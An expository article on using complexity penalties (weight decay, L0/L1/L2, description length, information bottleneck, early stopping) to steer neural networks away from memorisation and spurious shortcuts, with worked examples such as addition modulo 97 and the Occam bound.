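# Occam's razor as a guard against shortcuts in machine learning, and why its strength is hard to set

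## Shortcuts, general rules and the penalised objective

Occam's razor is the principle that, among explanations that fit the facts equally well, the simplest is preferable. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's numerical settings, called weights, until its answers match a set of examples. To apply the principle, the designer can add a penalty for complexity, so that training ends at the simplest model that matches the examples. The designer hopes that this model will also be right about cases outside those examples.

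Some such preference is necessary because training data rarely single out one solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this underspecification. A training procedure could return many different predictors with much the same error on data like the training data, and those predictors can behave very differently once the data change. In-distribution tests, which draw their cases from the same source as the training data, can't distinguish such predictors, but out-of-distribution tests, which draw them from a different source, sometimes can. Neural networks make the problem acute because they have enough weights to fit any dataset, even one with random labels, which is the starting point of *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). A perfect training score is therefore compatible with either the general rule, meaning the solution that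 stays correct on cases unlike those in the training data, or a shortcut, which scores well on the training data without that rule.

### Memorisation and spurious features

Shortcuts come in two kinds, and simplicity may act differently on them.

Memorisation means storing the answers to training examples one by one. Suppose someone labels a thousand photographs "cat" or "dog" by flipping a coin. Nothing in a photograph predicts its label, so a network that gets all thousand right has stored each photograph's label. On new photographs labelled the same way, it will be right about half the time.

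A spurious feature is an input cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The usual example, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work, is a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. A classifier that looks only at the background gets most of these photographs right but misclassifies a duck in a field. Average accuracy hides such errors, and for ordinary training on this benchmark, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on the subgroup where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy).

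A model can also combine a shortcut with memorisation. Bayat and colleagues built a toy problem, described in terms of cows and camels, in which the background (grass or sand) matched the animal in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. They scaled the background signal so that the model would learn it faster than the animal. When the inputs contained only these two signals, the model learned the background first, then had to shift to the animal to get the remaining 10% right, after which it generalised well. When each example also carried its own random noise, the model could use that noise to memorise the exceptions, so training loss fell to zero without the model shifting to the animal.

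That result gives some reason to hope that a penalty on memorisation would also help against spurious features, because the model could no longer handle exceptions so easily by memorising them. But the theorem Bayat and colleagues prove for this setting lets the penalty's strength shrink towards zero, so it doesn't show what a strong penalty would do.

A complexity penalty affects the two kinds of shortcut differently. A memorised solution needs a longer description with every example. A background detector is equally complex whether there are a hundred photographs or a million, and it may well be simpler than anything that recognises a bird. The penalty will remove a spurious feature that helps only rarely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a false pattern, "white means dog", which improves the answers only for white dogs, so the small gain in fit can be less than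 the added penalty. Water behind a waterbird improves the answers on most of the dataset, so this argument doesn't protect against a model relying on it.

### Average loss plus λ times complexity

The standard way to charge for complexity is to choose the weights w that minimise

J(w) = (1/n) Σ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · C(w)

Here n is the number of training examples, and each example has an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. C(w) is a measure of complexity, for instance the sum of the squared weights, written ‖w‖². The whole second term is the penalty, and λ is the penalty strength. Adding one unit of complexity improves the objective only if it lowers the average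 loss by more than λ.

When λ = 0, the objective measures only fit, so a memorised table scores as well as the general rule. When λ is very large, the simplest available model minimises the objective. If the penalty is on squared weights, that model is a network with all its weights at zero, which ignores its input.

It helps to write out a comparison. Let the general rule have average loss L_R and complexity C_R, and let a shortcut have L_S and C_S. The rule wins when

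L_R + λ·C_R < L_S + λ·C_S

If the general rule and the shortcut fit the training data equally well, their losses L_R and L_S cancel, and any positive λ favours whichever has the lower complexity, C_R or C_S. If the shortcut memorises the training labels, including a few errors that the rule does not reproduce, the rule is simpler but fits slightly worse. It is then preferred only if λ is above (L_R − L_S)/(C_S − C_R). If the shortcut is instead a background detector that misses some exceptions, and the rule is more complex but fits better, the rule is preferred only if λ is below (L_S − L_R)/(C_R − C_S). Memorisation therefore sets a lower bound on λ and a spurious feature sets an upper bound, but the lower bound is not guaranteed to be below the upper bound.

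Even a well-chosen penalty may leave several solutions tied. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, study networks that fit the observed data by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, and point out that many such networks can exist. These networks agree on the training examples but can differ on any other input.

### Description length, priors and the 1/n relation

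The most principled way to define C is through description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. Marty and colleagues treat learning as the task of sending someone the right answers by first sending the model and then correcting its predictions. An answer to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a certain and correct prediction takes no bits and a fifty-fifty guess takes one. The length of the corrections is therefore the training loss in another unit, and the length of the model is the penalty.

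The ideal version of the first part is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. No procedure can compute it in general, so every practical penalty is a substitute for it.

At most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*), and formal guarantees for short hypotheses rest on this limit. A description language therefore also acts as a prior, which is the probability each solution receives before anyone looks at the data. A description of ℓ bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ), so a solution whose description is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times more probable.

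The same correspondence holds for any penalty, and the derivation takes two lines. By Bayes' rule the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to P(data | w) · P(w). Take the negative logarithm, and the most probable weights are those that minimise

Σ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) − log P(w)

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) gives the standard case: a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior on the weights yields the squared-weight penalty. If the prior has mean zero and variance s², then −log P(w) is ‖w‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. This goes with the *summed* loss. To get back to the average loss, divide everything by n:

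λ = 1/(2ns²)

The λ that matches a fixed prior therefore falls as the dataset grows, because the prior counts for less relative to the evidence. With s = 1, λ is 0.00005 at 10,000 examples and 0.0000005 at a million. Keeping λ fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold amounts to assuming that typical weights are ten times smaller.

Published values of λ need care because conventions differ. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) uses the summed loss, so the coefficient does not depend on n. Bayat and colleagues average the loss but write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², so the matching λ is 1/(ns²).

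In practice, the best λ does sometimes fall like 1/n, though apparently for a different reason. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, trained image classifiers on subsets of the ImageNet photo collection, from 80,000 images up to 1.28 million, and found that the best weight decay fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The AdamW optimiser adapts its step size to each weight, so weight decay under AdamW is not the same as a squared-weight penalty. In their explanation, which involves no prior, the decay determines how many recent updates the final weights average over, and the best window covers about the same number of passes through the data whatever the size of the dataset.

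*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports another law for language-model training, which usually passes over the data once. In its fit, at fixed model size, batch size and learning rate, the best weight decay is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the amount of data. The paper also describes a default of 0.1 as standard practice. In both cases the direction agrees with the argument from the prior, but 1/(2ns²) is not a formula for setting weight decay in AdamW.

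### Addition modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 makes the bit-counting concrete. It adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, among others, in *Grokking*. A common set-up, used in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), is to train a network on a random half of the table and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, with no indication that 13 comes after 12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the table's p² input pairs (here p = 97) with the one shared operation that describes the rule.

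Each answer is one of 97 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂(97), or about 6.6 bits. If the rule takes 660 bits to write, it is shorter than the list of stored answers once there are more than about 100 examples.

| Training examples | Bits to memorise the answers | Bits for the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 330 | 660 |
| 100 | 660 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 6,600 | 660 |
| 4,704 (half the table) | about 31,000 | 660 |

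The figure of 660 bits is illustrative, but not absurd. Because the symbols are abstract, the rule has to list which number each one stands for. An ordering of 97 symbols takes log₂(97!), or about 505 bits, which leaves 155 for the addition itself. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, count the bits needed for memorising in the same way, but with 99 symbols, since their vocabulary includes the operator and the equals sign. They remark that the task may have a much shorter description, but do not try to measure it.

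Song and Ye found that a small network can store about 0.785 bits per parameter when the labels are random. At that rate, memorising half the table takes about 40,000 parameters. The network of Power and colleagues had about 400,000, so it very probably had ample room to memorise, even allowing for the difference in architecture. Song and Ye also found that, for several primes, the smallest networks to reach near-perfect training and test accuracy had slightly fewer parameters than memorising should require. Training can evidently find a solution more compact than the table, though the saving is much smaller than the theoretical one.

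When there is no rule to find, the bit count implies that networks can only memorise, and this is what Gu and colleagues found. They trained networks on randomly assembled 97 × 97 tables in which, as in an addition table, every symbol appears once in each row and column. All 24 runs fitted the training cells but ended with accuracy below 0.14% on the other cells, where guessing would give about 1%. By contrast, in 30 runs on addition tables with shuffled symbols, the median accuracy on unseen cells was 100%.

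Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y, again modulo 97. This formula is only a few characters longer than x + y, so in principle it should become a shorter description than the memorised examples almost as quickly. But the networks memorised the examples and never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from. A longer run might have ended differently, but networks evidently do not always find a rule easily just because it is short in algebra.

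The argument for a penalty therefore depends on two assumptions behind the arithmetic above. The first is that the general rule is simpler than both memorised answers and spurious features, by the measure the penalty uses. The second is that, if it is simpler, someone can set λ so that the general rule is the optimum of the penalised objective.

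## Ways of building a preference for simplicity into training

Whether the general rule counts as simpler than a shortcut depends on the complexity measure C(w) in the penalty. Designers can measure the size or number of the weights, the information stored in them, the information that passes through the network, or how sharply the output changes with the input. A network can score as simple on any of these measures and still be complicated in a way that the measure doesn't capture. The penalty must also have a slope to follow, because networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.

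### Size and number of weights

Three penalties act on the weights directly:

- L2: λ Σ wⱼ², the sum of the squared weights
- L1: λ Σ |wⱼ|, the sum of their absolute values
- L0: λ Σ 1[wⱼ ≠ 0], the number of weights that are not zero

An example with one weight brings out the difference. Let a be the value that fits the data best, and let the loss be ½(w − a)². Under L2 the optimum is a/(1 + 2λ), so large and small weights shrink by the same proportion. L1 moves the weight towards zero by λ, and leaves it at zero if |a| is below λ. L0 keeps the weight at a if a²/2 is above λ and otherwise removes it. With λ = 0.1:

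| Value that fits best | Under L2 | Under L1 | Under L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Under L2, a network with many small weights therefore counts as simple, and weights are almost never removed. L1 does remove weights, but it also shrinks the ones it keeps. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* that L0 does not cause this shrinkage. They add that AIC and BIC, two classical criteria for choosing among statistical models, are L0 penalties with particular values of λ.

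The L2 penalty has slope 2λw, which gradient descent can follow easily. The L1 penalty has a kink at zero, where plain gradient steps overshoot, so the usual remedy is a step that subtracts a fixed amount from the weight's magnitude and stops at zero. The L0 penalty is much harder to minimize because it is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope doesn't show which way to move a weight. Trying every combination of zero and non-zero weights would take 2^m trials for m weights.

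Louizos and colleagues got around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1. Every gate has an adjustable setting g. At each training step the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + g)/τ)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s − 0.1))

The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the gate has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. The number τ controls how often it ends up in between. The probability that a gate is at least partly open is sigmoid(g + 2.4τ), which is smooth in g, so the sum of these probabilities can replace the count of non-zero weights. With g = 0 and τ = 0.5, a gate is shut in about 23% of draws. After training, the noise is removed and each gate takes a fixed value.

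*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used the same gates. They are still used in specialised work such as *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which aims to model a material's behaviour with few enough parameters for an engineer to interpret. That paper uses random gates only in the first training pass and computes them deterministically afterwards.

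Pruning is a cruder way to simplify a network. The designer trains the full network, deletes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, and usually trains the rest a little longer. The deletion step needs no gradient, and the designer chooses what fraction of the weights to delete instead of choosing λ.

The nuclear norm applies the L1 idea to a whole weight matrix. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input along certain directions, and the penalty is their sum multiplied by λ, or λ Σ σᵢ(W). Like L1, it sets small values exactly to zero, so it favours matrices that pass on only a few independent combinations of their inputs. If two linear layers U and V follow one another with nothing in between, the nuclear norm of their product UV equals the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) among all pairs of layers with that product. An L2 penalty on both layers is therefore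 a nuclear-norm penalty on the combined matrix.

Networks that compute the same function can score differently on each of these measures. A ReLU unit, for example, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its incoming weight is 4 and its outgoing weight is 1, halving the first and doubling the second leaves the function unchanged but reduces the sum of squared weights from 17 to 8. If a normalisation step rescales a layer's output to a standard size, dividing all that layer's weights by 100 leaves the normalised output unchanged but cuts the layer's L2 penalty by a factor of 10,000.

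A network can also keep its weights small and few but "smuggle" information through their high precision, an objection that *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) raises to penalties on weight size. For example, weights of 0.73 and 0.7301958 have nearly the same L2 penalty and exactly the same L0 penalty, but the second takes many more bits to write down. A later section compares L1 and L2 with bit-counting in practice.

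### L2 and weight decay under Adam

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate α (the size of the step), L2 and weight decay are the same thing. The slope of λw² is 2λw, so a step on the penalised objective is

w ← w − α·∇loss − 2αλ·w = (1 − 2αλ)·w − α·∇loss

Adding λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent. Each step shrinks every weight by the fraction 2αλ, where α is the learning rate, and applies the ordinary gradient update. Changing α without adjusting λ therefore also changes the decay.

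Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by −α·m/√v (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). An L2 penalty adds 2λw to the gradient, so Adam divides this term by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the L2 term adds 0.001 to the gradient of each. If the typical gradient is 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the penalty shrinks the first by about 0.1α per step and the second by about 0.001α, a hundredth as much.

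Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the gradient and applied it separately. In the form that most current work uses, and that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the AdamW step is

w ← w − α·m/√v − αλ·w

Both weights in the example now shrink by αλ. Loshchilov and Hutter also proved that no L2 coefficient could reproduce this. They represent Adam's rescaling of the gradient as a matrix M. The two procedures take identical steps only if the decay term λw equals αλ′Mw for every w, where λ′ is the L2 coefficient, and that requires M to scale every weight by the same amount. If M stayed fixed, AdamW would minimise the loss plus a penalty on Σ sⱼwⱼ², where sⱼ is larger for weights with larger past gradients. But Adam's M changes at every step, so AdamW has no fixed penalised objective of that kind. The λ in AdamW is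 therefore a decay rate, and the comparison L_R + λC_R < L_S + λC_S from the previous section doesn't strictly apply to it.

"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adam with its best non-zero L2 penalty did about as well as Adam with no penalty. AdamW's test error was about 15% lower than that of Adam with L2. Longer runs needed less weight decay. The paper suggests making decay proportional to one over the square root of the number of training steps, but only as one possibility based on few experiments.

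It isn't clear that simplicity explains the gain. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that AdamW's advantage may come from how decay affects the speed at which each neuron's weights change direction. Under AdamW these speeds settle at similar values across the network, whereas under Adam with L2 they depend on the size of the gradients. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also treats decay largely as a way to control the growth of weights. It ties the coefficient λ to the current learning rate and reports steadier weight and gradient sizes. Where normalisation makes the size of a layer's weights irrelevant to its function, such an explanation seems more plausible to me than one based on Occam's razor.

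### Bits in the weights

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp proposed penalising the information in a network's weights, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They began by treating the bell-curve prior behind L2 as a code for the weights, agreed between sender and receiver. Under this code, the L2 penalty is a crude count of bits, apart from a constant for the precision. The constant is a weakness because it reflects sending every weight at the same fine precision, even where a rough value would do.

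Their remedy was to add noise. Each weight becomes a bell curve Q, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, in place of a single number. A large σ means that the network works with only a rough value of the weight. The agreed code corresponds to another bell curve P, the prior. The cost of such a noisy weight follows from what they called the "bits back" argument:

1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q.
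2. The sender transmits w using the code for P, which costs −log t − log P(w), where t is a very fine tolerance.
3. The sender transmits the network's errors. The receiver now has all the right answers, reruns the same training and so obtains Q.
4. Knowing Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. There were −log t − log Q(w) of them, and they count as a refund.

The tolerance t cancels, and the average net cost is

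KL(Q‖P) = E[log Q(w) − log P(w)]

with w drawn from Q. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For bell curves the average is easy to work out. The average of (w − μ)² under Q is σ², and the average of (w − μ_P)² is σ² + (μ − μ_P)², where μ_P and σ_P are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. Substituting both gives

KL = log(σ_P/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_P)²]/(2σ_P²) − ½

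With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this penalty is 10.0 bits for a weight of 1 known to within σ = 0.001. For a weight of 0.01 known to the same precision, it is 9.2 bits, although the L2 penalty is 10,000 times smaller. For a weight of 1 with σ = 0.5, it is only 1.2 bits. The penalty therefore depends on how precisely a weight is specified, which L2 does not measure.

Training minimises the expected loss under the noise plus the sum of the KL terms. Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected loss exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a version based on random sampling that works for most networks. In principle the method needs no λ, because both terms are measured in the same unit and the right coefficient is 1.

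Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective certain peptide molecules are, using 105 training cases and a network with 521 weights. When they applied the full weight cost from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and negative, and the network predicted the average answer for every molecule. They therefore started the cost's coefficient at 0.05 and raised it to 1 in stages. The best of five runs had an error of 0.286, on a scale where guessing the average scores about 1. The same network scored 0.967 without a penalty and 0.317 with a carefully chosen L2 penalty. Linear regression with an L2 penalty came close to the best result, at 0.291, but they had set that penalty using the test data.

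The solution that ignored the input also had the lowest total description length, which they called a "serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. With only 105 cases, a better fit apparently saved fewer bits than this code needed to describe the weights. Training reached the useful network by a favourable route, but that network did not minimise the stated objective.

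The count can also be too high or too low. The method adds noise to each weight independently, so it overstates the information when several weights could vary together without harm. It understates the total if the prior adapts to the data and the information needed to describe the prior isn't counted. Hinton and van Camp let the prior adapt and left out its description, which is harmless for a prior with a few parameters but wouldn't be for an elaborate one.

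Quantisation and weight sharing are more direct ways to save bits. Quantisation restricts each weight to a fixed list of values, so a weight with 16 equally likely values takes four bits. The number of bits then changes in jumps, which again leaves gradient descent without a slope to follow. Weight sharing makes groups of weights identical, as in networks that apply the same small detector at every position in an image. A softer version uses a prior made of several bell curves whose positions adapt during training, which pulls weights towards common values. In the peptide experiment, five such curves produced three fairly sharp clusters of weights. Quantisation is now common in deployed models, but mainly to save memory and computation.

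### Bits passed through the network

A different approach limits how much each input can tell the rest of the network. Let X be the input, Y the right answer and Z the internal code that some layer produces from X. The information bottleneck looks for a code that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Here β does the work of λ. A larger β gives a more compressed code in this convention, but some papers attach β to the other term, so that a larger value means less compression. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) puts several variants into a common notation. In one of them the penalty covers only what the code reveals about the input beyond what the answer already implies.

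Mutual information is hard to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a bound that a network can minimise:

J = average of { E[−log q(y|z)] + β·KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) }

The first part of the network turns input x into a bell curve p(z|x), and the second part predicts y from a random draw z. The exact penalty would compare p(z|x) with the average of p(z|x) over all inputs. Replacing that average with a fixed bell curve r(z) never lowers the penalty, so the penalty is always at least the number of bits z carries about x. The program computes the draw as z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise, so that gradients can pass through μ and σ.

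On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced the error from 1.38% to 1.13% with β = 0.001. Dropout, which removes units at random during training, gave 1.34%. The gain is modest, and they did not claim to have found the best regulariser. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code carried fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

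The variational autoencoder (VAE) uses the same penalty without labels. It compresses an input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Its training minimises

E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives, with the signs reversed, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. For a bell-curve code and a standard prior, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) gives the KL term in closed form:

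KL = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

Muñoz and Ramele (2026) derive the formula step by step in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*. The VAE uses the same formula as Hinton and van Camp, with μ_P = 0 and σ_P = 1, but applies it to codes instead of weights. Hinton and Zemel (1996) had already trained autoencoders to minimise description length in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, and Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, showed how to turn such variational objectives into code lengths with the bits-back argument. Alemi and colleagues note that the VAE is an unsupervised bottleneck with β fixed at 1. The β-VAE, described in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024), makes β adjustable. If the KL term is too strong, the code can end up carrying no information about the input, a failure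 known as posterior collapse.

These penalties measure the bits in the code but not the complexity of the computation that produces it, which is a serious gap in a guard against shortcuts. In the example of the thousand photographs with coin-flip labels, a network could store the whole list of labels in its early layers and pass on only "cat" or "dog". The code would carry one bit per photograph, the minimum for a perfect score, so this memorised solution would count as highly compressed. "Water or land" and "waterbird or landbird" are also both one-bit codes, even though the bird is harder to recognise than the background.

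### Roughness of the function

Another family looks at the function that the network computes and treats gentle variation as simple. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, measure this with a version of the Dirichlet energy:

E(f) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖²

The gradient is with respect to the input, so the formula averages how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each training example. A constant function has zero energy. For a linear model f(x) = Ax + b, the energy is the sum of the squared entries of A, which is the L2 penalty on A. For deeper networks, the energy has an advantage over L2 because it stays the same when one layer is rescaled against another, as in the ReLU example.

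A designer can add this energy to the objective, but each training step then takes more computation because it must differentiate a gradient. In image-classification experiments, Dherin and colleagues found that the energy also fell when they strengthened L2 regularization, a penalty on the largest singular value of each layer, or a penalty on steep slopes in the loss. Training on noisier labels lowered it too. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) had already suggested that gradient-based training limits this energy to some extent even without an added penalty.

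The energy is measured only at the training examples, so it misses roughness between them. A network that memorised its data as flat plateaus, one around each example, with cliffs in the gaps, would have zero energy. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge the general point that a function can have low energy and still be rough where there are no data. Smoothness is also an unreliable measure of simplicity for rules about symbols. Changing any digit in a string of ones and zeros changes whether the number of ones is even, so this rule is as rough as possible, yet it can be written in one line.

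Flatness concerns changes to the weights instead of the input. A minimum of the loss is flat if the weights can move some distance without increasing the loss much. One common penalty is λ‖∇_w loss‖², which steers training away from steep slopes. A flat minimum tolerates imprecise weights, which take fewer bits to write down. But flatness is subject to the rescaling problem. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but makes the loss twice as sensitive to the incoming weights and half as sensitive to the outgoing ones.

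### Indirect pressures

Some methods favour simplicity without putting a complexity term in the objective. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving. For one weight with loss ½h(w − a)², t steps of gradient descent from zero reach

w = [1 − (1 − αh)^t]·a

whereas the L2 optimum is w = a·h/(h + 2λ). When h is small, meaning that the data say little about this weight, these are roughly αth·a and (h/2λ)·a. They agree if λ = 1/(2αt), so stopping after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 resembles an L2 penalty with λ = 0.005. The resemblance holds for simple models near zero. In a deep network, early stopping keeps whatever the network learned first, and in the cows-and-camels problem of Bayat and colleagues that was the background.

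Dropout sets a random fraction p of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. For linear regression with squared error, averaging over the random choices gives the ordinary loss plus

[p/(1 − p)] · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

which is an L2 penalty with more weight on larger inputs. In deeper networks the effect is less tidy. Dropout discourages reliance on any single unit, but a network can still memorise if it keeps several copies of the same information.

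Using a small model limits complexity outright instead of penalising it. Song and Ye's storage figures imply that a model below a certain number of parameters cannot store the training answers, though it can still use a simple spurious feature. Limiting the training data has a less clear effect, because it gives a fixed prior more influence but also leaves fewer answers to memorise.

### Current practice

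Weight decay is the explicit penalty in routine use for large language models in 2025 and 2026. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compares the published recipes of leading open mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text. The recipes have converged on a weight decay of about 0.1 and an optimiser called Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at once. One of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens (word fragments). The developers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms that they apply weight decay to the parameters that Muon trains.

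The strength of weight decay is hard to judge from the quoted coefficient λ alone, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), the best setting for one 360-million-parameter model was a decay of 0.3 at a peak learning rate of 0.002, which shrank the weights by 0.06% per step at the peak. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro follows the same convention, its peak learning rate of 0.0002 and decay of 0.1 give 0.002% per step, thirty times less. Recipes also commonly exempt some parameters. The 0.1 decay in these open models does not apply to the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, so it does not limit the complexity of those layers.

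The measured benefit of weight decay can be small. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter model with different decay values. The model's loss on held-out text was 3.112 without weight decay, 3.096 at the best value of 0.2 (about 0.5% lower), and 3.106 at 0.5. The held-out text came from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't show whether weight decay discourages shortcuts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the value with the lowest pretraining loss can be 0.1 or higher, depending on the training regime.

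Researchers are also looking for alternatives to a constant weight decay coefficient. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares applying decay for only part of training with using no decay and with using the best constant value, in models of up to 3.4 billion parameters. *MuonGS* (2026) controls the size of the weights directly and has no decay coefficient to tune.

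People training smaller models often combine several pressures towards simplicity. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) used weight decay of 0.1, dropout of 0.1 and small networks to discourage memorising strings from artificial grammars. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) used dropout of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01 over four passes through its data. The KL term is standard for training VAEs, while noisy weights, L0 gates and direct penalties on roughness are still mostly research tools.

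| Family | Quantity counted | Differentiable? | Usual control knob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | Sum of squared weights | Yes | λ |
| Weight decay in AdamW | No fixed quantity; shrinks weights at each step | Not applicable | Decay rate λ, with the learning rate |
| L1 | Sum of absolute weights | Except at zero | λ |
| L0 | Number of non-zero weights | Only with random gates | λ |
| Pruning | Number of weights kept | No | Fraction removed |
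| Nuclear norm | Sum of a matrix's singular values | Except where one is zero | λ |
| Noisy weights | Bits in the weights (KL) | Yes | Coefficient on the KL term, 1 in theory |
| Quantisation and weight sharing | Bits per weight, or number of distinct weights | No, except in soft versions | Number of allowed values or groups |
| Information bottleneck and VAE | Bits about the input in the code | Yes, with a noisy code | β |
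| Dirichlet energy | Reaction of the output to small input changes | Almost everywhere | λ |
| Flatness | Reaction of the loss to small weight changes | Almost everywhere | λ |
| Early stopping | Training steps | No | Stopping time |
| Dropout | Nothing directly; adds noise | Yes, for each random draw | Dropout rate |
| Small model | Number of parameters | No | Width and depth |
| Limited data | Training examples | No | Dataset size |

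## The case that the simpler solution is the more general one

Suppose a penalty could count bits exactly, without the loopholes of the measures above. A list of exceptions to a half-right rule can grow with the data, as a memorised table does, while a complete rule stays the same length. The case for using the penalty would rest on how few short descriptions there are. At most 1,024 predictors have a description of ten bits or fewer, but there are 2^1000 ways to label a thousand photographs "cat" or "dog". If someone chose the thousand labels by flipping a coin, the chance that any of those short predictors would match them all is at most 2^10/2^1000, or 2^(−990). So when a ten-bit predictor matches a thousand labels, luck is not a credible explanation. The predictor must reflect some regularity in the source of the data, which should also hold for new cases from that source.

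### The Occam bound

Yang and colleagues prove a version of this argument as a theorem. It assumes n examples drawn independently from one source. A predictor's error is the probability that it is wrong on a new example from that source. The language for describing predictors must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and no complete description may be the start of a longer one. The second requirement ensures that the sum of 2^(−K) over all predictors is at most 1, where K is the length of each predictor's description in bits.

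1. Take one predictor whose error is above some threshold ε. The chance that it gets all n examples right is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. Give each predictor its own threshold, ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. The chance in step 1 is then at most δ · 2^(−K).
3. Add up these chances over all predictors. Because the 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, the total is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every predictor that fits all n examples satisfies

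error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

The bound holds for all predictors at once, so it doesn't matter how training found the one it returned.

For the 660-bit rule for addition modulo 97, with n = 3,000 random entries from the table and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is 457.5 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound is 460.5/3,000, or about 0.15. The bound is loose, because the correct rule has an error of zero. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 46,000 draws, nearly five times the number of entries in the table. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to 0.001 adds only about 0.001 to the bound.

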